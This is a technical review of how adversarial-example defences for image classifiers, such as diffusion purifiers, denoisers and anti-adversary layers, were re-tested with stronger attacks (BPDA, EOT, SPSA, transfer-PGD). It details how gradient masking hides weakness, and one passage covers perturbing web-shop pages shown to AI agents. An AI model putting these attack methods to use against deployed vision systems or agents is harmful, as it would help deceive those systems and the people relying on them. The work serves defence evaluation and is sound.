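Most of the fall came in 2023, when Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient with ordinary backpropagation through a shortened purifier. Exact gradients have since lowered the figure by at most a few points. Lee and Kim, like Dou and colleagues, tested on 512 images. At that sample size, a result of 45% has a margin of error of about 4 points. The last five figures are therefore too close to rank the attacks, especially since the classifiers and scoring differ.

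The *DiffAttack* result depends heavily on how one counts successes. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and checked the saved images with fresh noise, they measured 55.49% robust accuracy with one purification per image and 61.57% with 50. Averaging 50 purifications also raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33%. They warn that an evaluation overstates an attack if it records a success the first time the defence fails on any random run. Their own attack got slightly stronger under the same check, so its successes did not depend on favourable random noise.

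Robust accuracy also depends on the purifier's settings. *DiffAttack* found that a moderate amount of noise gave the best robust accuracy, because adding little noise makes the attacker's gradients easier to compute and adding a lot lowers clean accuracy. Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of only 35.29% for a version of the purifier with discrete denoising steps, again scored on 50 purifications.

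Two more recent attacks do not fit in the table. DiffHammer (2024) combines several purifications in a different way from EOT's plain average. Wang and colleagues ran it through a small surrogate purifier on larger photographs with a budget of 4/255, and it fooled DiffPure on 47.2% of images (52.8% robust accuracy). DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) uses low-frequency perturbations. According to *TARO* (2026), it reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

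That 0.0% does not continue the series above, because DiffBreak limits the change by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and does not cap the change to each pixel. When Wang and colleagues held DiffBreak to the same LPIPS distance as their own attack, it succeeded on 53.0% of images behind DiffPure, and their attack succeeded on 63.6%. Both attacks went through a surrogate purifier, so DiffBreak might do better with gradients through DiffPure itself. Even so, the 0.0% is probably due in part to DiffBreak's freedom to change individual pixels by more than the usual budget.

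### One surrogate against eight purifiers

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between transfer-PGD and an attack that accounts for purification. They placed each of eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked 500 images with a budget of 4/255. The first attack ran PGD on the classifier alone. The second, PGDTransfer, ran 40 steps of PGD through a surrogate purifier and the classifier, averaging over five noise draws per step. The surrogate was a diffusion purifier with a DDIM sampler, which can skip denoising steps and here used only three.

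Transfer-PGD builds the image without using the purifier. In this study, it corresponds to the attack labelled PGD, not the one labelled PGDTransfer.

The table gives the share of images misclassified. The last two columns subtract each pipeline's errors on clean images.

| Purifier | Clean images | PGD on the classifier | PGDTransfer | Increase under PGD | Increase under PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
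| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 18.4 | 81.2 |
| Gaussian filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 21.8 | 85.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 8.8 | 71.6 |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 1.2 | 58.8 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 17.2 | 73.2 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 | 53.4 |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 1.6 | 65.2 |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 4.0 | 89.0 |

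DiffPure misclassified 24 of the 500 images without any attack and 30 under transfer-PGD. An evaluator who ran only transfer-PGD would report 94.0% robust accuracy, but PGDTransfer reduced it to 36.4%. Transfer-PGD also had little effect on SSNI, which kept 93.8% accuracy, but PGDTransfer reduced that to 8.8%.

The study gives average success rates of 25.7% for plain PGD and 80.4% for PGDTransfer. Both averages include the undefended ResNet-50, where plain PGD succeeded every time. Over the eight purifiers alone, the plain PGD average falls to 16.5%, while the PGDTransfer average barely changes, at 79.5%. Subtracting clean errors lowers these to 9.2% and 72.2%.

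Clean errors matter less in a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the pipeline outputs a particular wrong class. With a budget of 16/255 and DiffPure as the preprocessor, PGD on the classifier produced the chosen label on 0.0% of images, and PGDTransfer did so on 66.0%. So PGDTransfer's advantage does not come from images that were already close to failing.

The choice of surrogate made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues built the attack through a mean or Gaussian filter, it succeeded on nearly every image behind both filters, but on only 7.4% and 7.8% of images behind DiffPure. Subtracting clean errors leaves about 3 percentage points, scarcely more than transfer-PGD achieves without using a preprocessor. This result fits the study's sensitivity maps.

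Strengthening the surrogate soon yields little improvement for the extra computation. Against DiffPure, the attack's success rate was 57.6% with one denoising step, 63.6% with three and 64.0% with five. Increasing the number of noise draws from one to five raised the success rate from 49.0% to 63.6% and the time per image from 2.2 to 2.3 minutes. Ten draws raised the rate to 67.4%, but the work no longer fitted in memory at once and each image took 21.4 minutes.

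The experiment favours the attacker in two ways. First, the surrogate and every target share the exact same ResNet-50, so the attack only has to transfer between purifiers. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier should expect lower success rates. Transfer-PGD has the exact classifier too, so the comparison between the two attacks is fair in this respect. Second, the surrogate uses the same diffusion length, 150 time steps, as four of the five diffusion purifiers, though this can't explain the results for JPEG and the filters.

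Some attacks get past DiffPure without using any purifier. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, tested 23 transfer attacks on ImageNet and found DiffPure vulnerable to those that produce what they call robust perturbations. The attackers also had no access to the target's classifier and used a network with a different architecture. Plain PGD can therefore fail against DiffPure when another attack that also ignores the purifier succeeds. However, the perturbation budget was 16/255, so the result does not show that such attacks would succeed at 4/255.

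## Published defences tested again with stronger attacks

When researchers repeated published tests with attacks on the whole pipeline, they measured robust accuracies that were lower by a few to 75 percentage points. They measured the 75-point drop in 2018, on the guided denoiser.

### The denoiser and pixel deflection in 2018

Liao and colleagues trained this denoiser on images attacked with one to eight gradient steps and tested it on new images attacked with one or four. They computed all of these attacks without the denoiser. They reported an accuracy of 75.2% with a budget of 4/255, which fell only to 69.2% with 16/255. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repeated the test on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255 and also measured 75%. When they ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy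 fell to 0% with the same budget, an eighth of the largest that Liao and colleagues had used.

Athalye and Carlini also reduced accuracy to 0%, using unmodified PGD with a budget of 4/255. When they chose a wrong label in advance, the pipeline gave that label on every image.

Prakash and colleagues tested pixel deflection with six attacks built on the undefended ResNet-50, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. With a majority vote over ten runs, the defence's accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 98.0% across the attacks, compared with 4.8% to 26.3% for the network alone. The defence kept 83.7% accuracy against the attack closest to PGD. That attack stopped as soon as an image fooled the network, so its images had probably only just crossed the decision boundary.

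Athalye and Carlini used BPDA for the random pixel swaps, which have no useful gradient, and reduced accuracy to 0%. They also ran a targeted attack and counted a success only if the pipeline gave the chosen label in nine out of ten runs. The targeted attack succeeded on 97% of images, so its success did not depend on lucky random draws.

Uesato and colleagues tested three more preprocessors. One of them, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable pixel values.

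| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under an attack on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |

The 36% for random resizing comes from an attack on 21 fixed resizing patterns, which resemble the pipeline more closely than the bare classifier does. The other figures in that column come from attacks on the classifier alone.

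JPEG compression and PixelDefend gave no usable gradient, so Uesato and colleagues estimated one from the pipeline's outputs. Their method, called SPSA, draws a random pattern v with +1 or −1 for each pixel value, runs the pipeline on two copies of the image and computes

v · [L(F(x + cv), y) − L(F(x − cv), y)] / 2c

where c is a small constant. If the loss is higher at x + cv than at x − cv, the estimate points along v, and otherwise it points the opposite way. The attacker averages the estimates from many patterns. Each comparison covers a finite distance, so it can pick up changes that rounding hides from an ordinary gradient.

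As a check, SPSA was also run on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept 51% accuracy, compared with 47% under PGD. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. The preprocessor defences therefore did not fail merely because SPSA defeats every defence.

The weakness was known before 2018. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Gu and Rigazio on handwritten digits, in which a denoising network stopped attacks built on the classifier alone. However, when the attack was built on both networks together, the combination was easier to fool than the classifier by itself.

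### Closed-loop control and self-supervised purification

A later group of defences solves a small optimisation problem for each input before assigning a label. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine of these in 2022, including SODEF, whose reported gain disappeared. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues proposed closed-loop control, which corrects the values inside the network and leaves the image unchanged. It compares each layer's output with the nearest pattern typical of clean images, then adds offsets that reduce the difference. Like SODEF, it is related to preprocessor defences, and f is the network without the offsets. Chen and colleagues reported 50% robust accuracy with a budget of 2/255, but only 11% with 8/255.

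Croce and colleagues could not obtain the trained network or all the settings, so they trained their own and searched for settings that came close to the published results. Their version classified 89.1% of clean images correctly. They then ran 20 steps of PGD on the plain network with a budget of 2/255, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. When they transferred these images to the defended network, it kept 34.5% accuracy. Next they repeated the 20 steps using BPDA. At each step they computed the defence's offsets, held them fixed and took the gradient through the corrected network. Accuracy fell to 9.5%. Since the number of steps and the budget were unchanged, this 25-point drop comes from the better gradient. APGD with the same approximation reduced accuracy further, to 5.6%.

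In 2020, Shi and colleagues proposed a purifier that relies on self-supervision, which means training on a task that needs no labels. In the version that Croce and colleagues tested, the task is consistency, meaning that the classifier should give the same output for two randomly altered copies of an image. The purifier changes the image in five steps to bring the two outputs closer. It repeats this with eleven different limits on the size of the change, then keeps the result whose two outputs differ least.

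The original test transferred images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε, and reported 51.0% robust accuracy. In that paper, FGSM often lowered accuracy more than PGD did. Croce and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, because PGD takes many steps and should be at least as strong as a single-step attack.

Ordinary BPDA uses the classifier's gradient only at the final purified image. Croce and colleagues averaged it with the gradients at the intermediate images, which pushes the purifier's whole path towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps of APGD, robust accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 0.0% for the classifier without purification. The defence therefore added less than 4 points of robust accuracy and took 518 times as long to run.

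### AID-purifier

The remaining defences sit in front of classifiers that already have some robustness from adversarial training. *AID-Purifier* (2021), by Hwang, Lee and Rhee, adds a small discriminator network that takes the outputs of two layers of the frozen classifier as input and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. The purifier then changes the image in ten signed gradient steps to lower this probability. On CIFAR-10 it can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the same limit as the attacker's.

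Hwang and colleagues trained the discriminator on images made by running PGD on the frozen classifier. They multiplied each perturbation by 1.5, or by 2 for some data, then blended the result with the clean image in random proportions. This taught the discriminator to recognise both weak and strong perturbations, but all of them came from attacks on the classifier alone.

Their main tests used the same kind of attack. With a standard adversarially trained classifier, the lowest accuracy under four attacks rose from 51.64% to 52.65% on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues found a larger apparent gain when they transferred attacks, and then a loss when they attacked the pipeline using APGD with BPDA. They tested 1,000 images from each dataset, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

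| System and attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| AID-purifier, transferred attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| AID-purifier, direct attack | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

In the transfer test on CIFAR-10, the purifier appears to protect 67 more images per 1,000 than the classifier alone, but under the direct attack it protects 55 fewer. The CIFAR-100 result is similar, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

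SVHN is the exception, because the purifier still improved on the classifier under direct attack. A longer attack, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, reduced the purifier's accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%, which is still 14.5 points above the classifier's 10.5%. The gain measured in the transfer test was 51.5 points.

The SVHN classifier was unusually poor even without an attack. Hwang and colleagues measured its clean accuracy at 67.39%, while the same architecture reached 96.19% with ordinary training. Adding the purifier raised clean accuracy to 89.20%. The purifier corrected more than a fifth of unattacked images, so it was making up for poor training as well as removing perturbations. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with 86% clean accuracy and more than 40% robust accuracy. Retraining the classifier would therefore have helped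 considerably more than adding the purifier did.

### Reversing the attack with natural supervision

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) based the purifier in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* on contrastive learning. They trained a small network on the classifier's features to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and dissimilar outputs for different images. An attack on the classifier tends to disturb these outputs too, though the attacker did not target them. The purifier searches for a small change to the image that restores the expected pattern, using 40 gradient steps in the tests.

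With a strong adversarially trained classifier, the published robust accuracies were 67.79% under AutoAttack, 64.64% under PGD and 63.83% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. All three attacks were built on the classifier alone and then transferred to the defended system. AutoAttack is normally the strongest of the three, but it looked weakest here because it returned the clean image whenever it failed to fool the classifier.

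Croce and colleagues reproduced this pattern and then attacked the pipeline:

- Transferred AutoAttack left 67.0% accuracy.
- Transferred APGD, keeping the highest-loss images, left 63.9%.
- APGD through the pipeline, with BPDA and 16 random draws per step, left 58.4%.

The classifier alone had 59.4% accuracy under APGD. The defence's apparent gain was 7.6 points with AutoAttack and 4.5 with APGD, and the direct attack removed all of it. Croce and colleagues conclude that the defence weakens the classifier, but a one-point difference is weak evidence for that. When they fixed the purifier's random choices, accuracy fell to 56.4%.

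The published code complicates the comparison because the purifier judges whether an image's features are distinctive by comparing them with those of other images in the same batch, which the attacker had also altered in the tests. Croce and colleagues had to use batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the computation on one processor, which may have hurt the defence, but their results with transferred attacks were still close to the published figures. They also wrote a version that used a separate set of comparison images the attacker could not see. In that version, the defence showed no gain over the classifier alone, even against transferred APGD, so the original gain may have depended on how the tests grouped the images.

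### Hedge Defense

Hedge Defense needs no additional network. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, start from the input plus random noise, then take 20 gradient steps that increase the sum

−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_C

where p₁ to p_C are the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its C classes. The sum is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so increasing it makes the classifier more certain of something. Wu and colleagues reason that adversarial training makes the loss flatter for the correct class than for the others. If the purifier pushes against every class at once, the wrong label should give way before the correct one.

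The defence was tested on images attacked through the classifier alone. With the strongest classifier, the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%, and under Square, an attack that only queries the model, from 71.76% to 83.30%. When an image counted as broken if any of nine attacks worked on it, the gain shrank to 2.5 points, from 66.15% to 68.61%.

Wu and colleagues note that Square and several other attacks transferred badly because they stop close to the decision boundary. With an ordinary classifier, one such attack left 0.04% accuracy without the defence and 84.29% with it. Random noise did just as well as the defence, at 84.37%. But the pooled attacks left 0.00% in both cases.

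Croce and colleagues had no official code, so they implemented Hedge Defense from the description. For their stronger attack, they shortened the defence from 20 steps to 5 and ran APGD with BPDA through this shorter version, averaging over four random starts. They then scored the images on the full 20 steps. This is also a transfer attack, strictly speaking, but its surrogate includes the purifier. They tested three adversarially trained classifiers from earlier papers:

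| Classifier | Alone | Hedge Defense, attack built on the classifier | Hedge Defense, attack built on the shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020 | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% |

The apparent gains of 3 to 9 points almost disappeared, and the defence scored slightly lower in front of the first classifier than that classifier did alone. Pooling the two attacks lowered the last two pipelines to 59.2% and 45.2%, within 0.2 points of their classifiers alone.

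### Why the base classifier matters

The size of the error depends strongly on how robust the classifier was without the defence. The next table sorts these results by the robust accuracy of the classifier alone. It shows how many percentage points the defence appeared to add under a transferred attack, and how many it added when the attacker took the defence into account.

| Defence | Classifier alone | Gain under transferred attack | Gain under stronger attack |
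|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' purifier | 0.0% | +51.0 | +3.7 |
| Closed-loop control, 2/255 | 0.0% | +34.5 | +5.6 |
| AID-purifier, SVHN, 12/255 | 10.5% | +51.5 | +14.5 |
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | +9.0 | −5.1 |
| Hedge Defense, weakest classifier | 45.0% | +9.1 | +0.8 |
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | +6.7 | −5.5 |
| Hedge Defense, middle classifier | 59.2% | +6.3 | +0.4 |
| Mao and colleagues' purifier | 59.4% | +4.5 | −1.0 |
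| Hedge Defense, strongest classifier | 63.0% | +2.9 | −1.9 |

When the base classifier has almost no robustness, nearly every correct answer under a transferred attack counts as a gain, and a direct attack can remove nearly all of them. An adversarially trained classifier already resists attacks on many images. A purifier that makes only small changes leaves most of those answers intact under either attack, so the transferred and direct attack scores can differ only on the remaining images.

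The errors in the lower rows are smaller but can be just as misleading. Improvements to adversarially trained classifiers are often a few points, so an overstatement of 5 to 14 points is enough to make a useless or harmful purifier look like an improvement.

This pattern depends on the purifier making small changes. AID-purifier and Hedge Defense can each change a CIFAR-10 pixel by at most 8/255, so the classifier never receives an image more than 16/255 from the clean one. The guided denoiser has no such limit, and Zhou and colleagues found that the denoiser removed most of the robustness of adversarially trained classifiers.

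A transfer test does not always greatly overstate a defence's robustness when the base classifier is weak. AID-purifier in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored only 1.35% under the strongest transferred attack that Hwang and colleagues used. The transfer test had already shown that the defence failed, and a direct attack could lower the score by at most another 1.35 percentage points.

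An evaluator also has to measure the classifier's robustness with a strong attack, because the training method is not a reliable guide to it. Qian and colleagues, whose defence was among the nine, had trained their classifier on attacked images, and it kept 65.40% accuracy under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack. APGD with several losses reduced that accuracy to 7.7%. The accuracy of the full defence fell from a reported 65.07% to 12.6%, much as it did for the defences at the top of the table.

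### JPEG compression and noise in 2026

The same gap appears in more recent tests outside ordinary photo classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* attacked web-shop pages shown to AI agents, using visible perturbations. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. When the attacks used BPDA for the compression and averaged over two draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 8.3% with JPEG and 12.1% with noise.

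The samples were small, but the drops were well outside the margins of error. For JPEG, the 95% confidence interval was 28.3% to 51.7% under the weaker attack and 1.7% to 16.7% under the stronger one. Both preprocessors and both attack techniques were already years old, so the researchers needed no new method to expose the weakness. Wang and colleagues found even larger drops for diffusion purifiers.

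### The argument that full attacks were infeasible

Several designers had considered attacks on their full defence and argued that these would fail or be impractical. PixelDefend's designers thought a gradient attack impractical because the gradients vanish over the purifier's many steps. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about closed-loop control, and added that an attacker would have to drive the offsets to zero. Croce and colleagues answer that an attacker can approximate the gradients, and that the network may misclassify an image even when the offsets are not zero.

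Mao and colleagues also assumed that a successful attacker must leave the defence with nothing to do. Their defence-aware attack maximises

classification loss − λ · contrastive loss

on the attacked image. It searches for an image that fools the classifier and also looks natural to the contrastive network, with λ setting the balance. Any budget spent on looking natural is no longer available for fooling the classifier. Mao and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker, who can either ignore the purifier or weaken the attack. They also expected the alternative, a gradient attack that alternates between purifying and attacking, to be unstable.

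This argument is weak because an attacker only needs an image that is misclassified after purification, not one that the purifier leaves unchanged. The formula measures the classification loss on the raw image, as transfer-PGD does, so an attacker who knows the defence can still miss such images. Hwang and colleagues used a similar formula with their discriminator. In both papers the adaptive attack was no more effective than the transferred one, although Croce and colleagues advise evaluators to expect it to be more effective.

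The argument based on computation is stronger. The five optimisation-based defences described above took between 40 and 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone, and an attacker has to run them at every step. Croce and colleagues suggest that this could become an advantage if a defence made attackers use even more computation than the defender. For closed-loop control, however, 20 steps with an approximate gradient removed most of the reported robustness.

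The surviving accuracy is also harder to trust when an attack needs a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues warn that a longer search than they could practically run might have found more adversarial examples against PixelDefend. In 2026, Du and colleagues still described purifiers with many random steps as difficult to evaluate because of their memory use and unstable results.

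## When transfer-PGD beats a direct attack on the pipeline

Attacks through the whole pipeline F are usually stronger than attacks built on the base classifier f, but they are sometimes weaker. A direct attack depends on F's gradient, which some preprocessors make useless while leaving the image, or at least its label, almost unchanged. Transfer-PGD does not use F's gradient, so it can break a pipeline that a direct attack barely affects.

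### Gradients that mislead the attacker

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) calls gradient masking one of the most common reasons that a defence looks effective but is later broken. A model masks its gradients if the gradient around an image does not point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues note that designers can cause this on purpose or by accident, by removing the gradient, making it too small or adding noise to it. For example, colour rounding removes the gradient, and a very confident classifier shrinks it.

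A smooth, deterministic preprocessor can also make the gradient useless. As a constructed illustration, suppose g changes each pixel value x to

g(x) = x − 0.002 · sin(5000x)

No pixel changes by more than 0.002, or about half a level on the 0 to 255 scale. The four-pixel classifier's score therefore changes by at most 0.002 × (3 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 0.016. The transfer-PGD image scores −0.5 on f, so it scores between −0.516 and −0.484 on F and still fools the pipeline.

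The slope of g, 1 − 10cos(5000x), swings between −9 and 11 about three times within a single grey level. It is negative for about 47% of pixel values, and at those values a direct attack moves the pixel the wrong way. The table compares three four-step runs, each with a step size of 0.025 and a budget of 0.1. The scores on F differ from those on f by at most 0.016.

| Attack | Final image | Score on f |
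|---|---|---|
| Transfer-PGD | (0.500, 0.700, 0.300, 0.500) | −0.5 |
| Direct, from the clean image | (0.550, 0.650, 0.300, 0.400) | −0.2 |
| Direct, starting with every pixel 0.0006 brighter | (0.651, 0.551, 0.401, 0.301) | 0.6 |

The direct attack from the clean image succeeds partly by luck, because the slope is positive at all four starting values. Even so, pixel 4 never reaches 0.5 as it should. It alternates between 0.4 and 0.425, because the slope at 0.425 is negative and the next step returns it to 0.4. In the last run the slope is negative at every starting value, so all four pixels first move the wrong way, and the attack never fools the pipeline, however many steps it takes.

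An attacker who only queries the pipeline can avoid this problem by comparing outputs over a larger distance. Between two pixel values 0.01 apart, the ripple changes the difference in output by at most 0.004, so the attacker measures a slope between 0.6 and 1.4, which always has the right sign.

Transfer-PGD avoids only the gradient masking that the preprocessor g introduces. If the base classifier f masks its own gradients, an attack on f fails too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, a momentum version of PGD left one ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255. With that budget an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should have been 0%. The study attributes the failure to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss. An evaluator should therefore check that PGD breaks f before relying on the transferred images.

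### A denoiser that hides the gradient

Boytsov and colleagues found extreme gradient masking with no apparent cause in a pipeline that put DnCNN, a denoising network, in front of a frozen classifier. DnCNN is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which carries the image past the network's layers so the layers only compute a correction. Skip connections normally help gradients flow.

The denoiser was trained by running PGD on the combined network and updating only the denoiser's weights. The learning rate was around one millionth, and training lasted at most one pass through the data, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR usually takes dozens. The resulting denoiser was close to the identity, so it hardly affected clean accuracy and left perturbations built on the base classifier f largely intact.

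The next table covers 500 CIFAR-10 test images with an attack budget of 8/255. Each classifier was adversarially trained with the budget in the first column. Each ensemble contains three such pipelines and picks one at random for each prediction or gradient.

| Training budget of f | System | Clean | After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After adding Square | Transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
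| 2/255 | One pipeline | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 4/255 | One pipeline | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 8/255 | One pipeline | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 2/255 | Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | Random ensemble | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | Random ensemble | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

In the first row, the gradient attacks lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. Square, a query attack, lowered it to 41.0%, and APGD built on the bare classifier lowered it to 15.2%. By the one-sided bound, worst-case robust accuracy on these images is at most 15.2%.

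The AutoAttack results would also have misled anyone comparing the three ensembles. AutoAttack with Square ranks the ensemble trained with 2/255 first and the one trained with 8/255 last, while transferred APGD reverses the order. The 2/255 ensemble's AutoAttack score of 90.8% would have beaten the best CIFAR-10 entry then on RobustBench, a leaderboard based on AutoAttack, by almost 20 points. RobustBench does not accept random defences, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on them in their own evaluations.

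The contrast is even sharper with ordinary classifiers. This table is for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, again with a budget of 8/255. The PGD attack took 50 steps from each of five starting points. The last column is for an attack that uses f's gradient in place of the pipeline's, which Boytsov and colleagues did not run where PGD had already succeeded.

| System | Clean | PGD | Square | PGD with f's gradient |
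|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One network with the denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of three networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random ensemble of three, with denoisers | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Of the two attacks, the denoiser stops only PGD and the random ensemble stops only Square. Together they stop both, but the system can still be broken almost completely. Against the single network with the denoiser, AutoAttack's gradient attacks did better than PGD but still left accuracy at 75%.

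Boytsov and colleagues call the attack in the last column a variant of BPDA. Ordinary BPDA takes f's gradient at g(x), but they took it at x because the denoiser changes x so little. Their updates are therefore the same as transfer-PGD's, and ten steps reduced the single pipeline's accuracy to 0%. Results were similar for a vision transformer on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. With the denoiser in place, its accuracy was 79% under PGD and 0% under the attack with f's gradient.

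They did not identify what causes the masking. In pipelines built on a ResNet-152, they found no infinite or undefined gradients and no sign of vanishing ones, but the gradients had more extreme values than those of an ordinary network, by one or two orders of magnitude. A fine ripple like the one in the sine example would produce large gradients, but nobody has shown that the denoiser creates one. The training method may have contributed, because it rewarded any change to the denoiser that made PGD fail. Carlini and colleagues warn that adversarial training can overfit to its own attack by masking the gradients.

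### A compressor with useless gradients

*Keep It Real* contains a similar case with a preprocessor that was not trained as a defence. The paper puts several image compressors, all neural networks except JPEG, in front of a ResNet-50 and attacks them on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The first BPDA column uses the identity as the stand-in, and the second uses a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor.

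| Compressor | Clean | Transfer-PGD | Direct PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 57.6% | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, high-realism setting | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Direct PGD had no effect on Hyperprior, while transfer-PGD lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The gradient through Hyperprior was no more useful than noise. In a longer test with 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy was 79.2% with the true gradient and 78.7% with random numbers in its place.

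For all the other compressors in the study, the direct attack was far stronger than transfer-PGD, as is usual. So an evaluator can't assume that a learned or complicated preprocessor masks its gradients, and has to run both attacks.

Even where transfer-PGD beats the direct attack, BPDA can be stronger. Against Hyperprior, transfer-PGD left 27.2% accuracy, and BPDA with the U-Net removed nearly all of that. Both attacks avoid the bad gradient, but BPDA keeps the real compressor in the forward pass and corrects the image at every step. This makes little difference with the near-identity denoiser, because the preprocessed image is almost the same as the original.

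### A preprocessor that keeps every label

A preprocessor can change the image a great deal and still leave transfer-PGD as effective as it was on f. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) add a layer that makes the classifier more confident in whatever label it already prefers. The layer

1. finds the label ŷ that f gives the incoming image,
2. takes two signed gradient steps of 0.15 that lower the cross-entropy loss for ŷ, and
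3. passes the resulting image to f.

On the four-pixel classifier, the two steps change each pixel by 0.3. The clean image's score rises from 0.3 to 2.7, and the transfer-PGD image's score falls from −0.5 to −2.9. Both scores move away from zero, so neither changes sign. If no image's score changes sign, then F(x) = f(x) everywhere, and the two systems have the same adversarial examples. Transfer-PGD therefore succeeds on F as often as on f, even though g changes every pixel by three times the attacker's budget.

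Croce and colleagues conclude that the layer cannot add any real robustness. Numerical errors can change a label, but they found this to be rare. Any measured gain must come from masking, because with the layer the classifier is confident almost everywhere and its loss is nearly flat. This hinders both PGD and query attacks that rely on confidence scores, such as Square.

They tested the layer in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255:

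| Attack | Classifier alone | With the anti-adversary layer |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest result reported by Alfarra and colleagues | not applicable | 79.2% |
| RayS, which sees only labels, 10,000 queries | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| APGD built on the classifier | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Alfarra and colleagues tried an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, but it left accuracy at 86.0% with and without the layer, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's group used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too early.

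Alfarra and colleagues claimed worst-case improvements even under attacks tailored to the layer. According to Croce and colleagues, Alfarra and colleagues also noted that attacks transferred from f easily bypass it. Alfarra and colleagues argued that worst-case results may not matter much in deployment, since commercial services usually hide their models, and proved under certain assumptions that the layer increases the number of queries one query attack needs. The defence may slow attackers who rely on confidence scores. But RayS needs neither the model's weights nor its confidence scores, so hiding the model does not preserve the reported 79.2%.

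### Removing only the part that masks

An attacker can escape gradient masking by removing only part of the defence. Zhang and colleagues examined a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network using a function called CrossMax. CrossMax turned out to be the main source of the masking. They replaced it with a simple average, ran PGD on that version and tested the resulting images on the original defence.

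On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy and PGD through the full defence left 54.0%. The attack built on the version without CrossMax left 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered this to 27.5%, and more steps, more random draws and a different loss brought it down to 11.3%.

This surrogate still contains the random resizing and noise, so its images are suited to those transformations, which plain transfer-PGD would also have dropped. When a preprocessor both filters the perturbation and masks the gradient, the attacker should keep the filtering and replace the part that masks. For example, suppose g averaged pairs of pixels and then applied the sine ripple. An attack on f alone would fail because of the averaging, and a direct attack could fail because of the ripple, but an attack through the averaging and f, without the ripple, would succeed.

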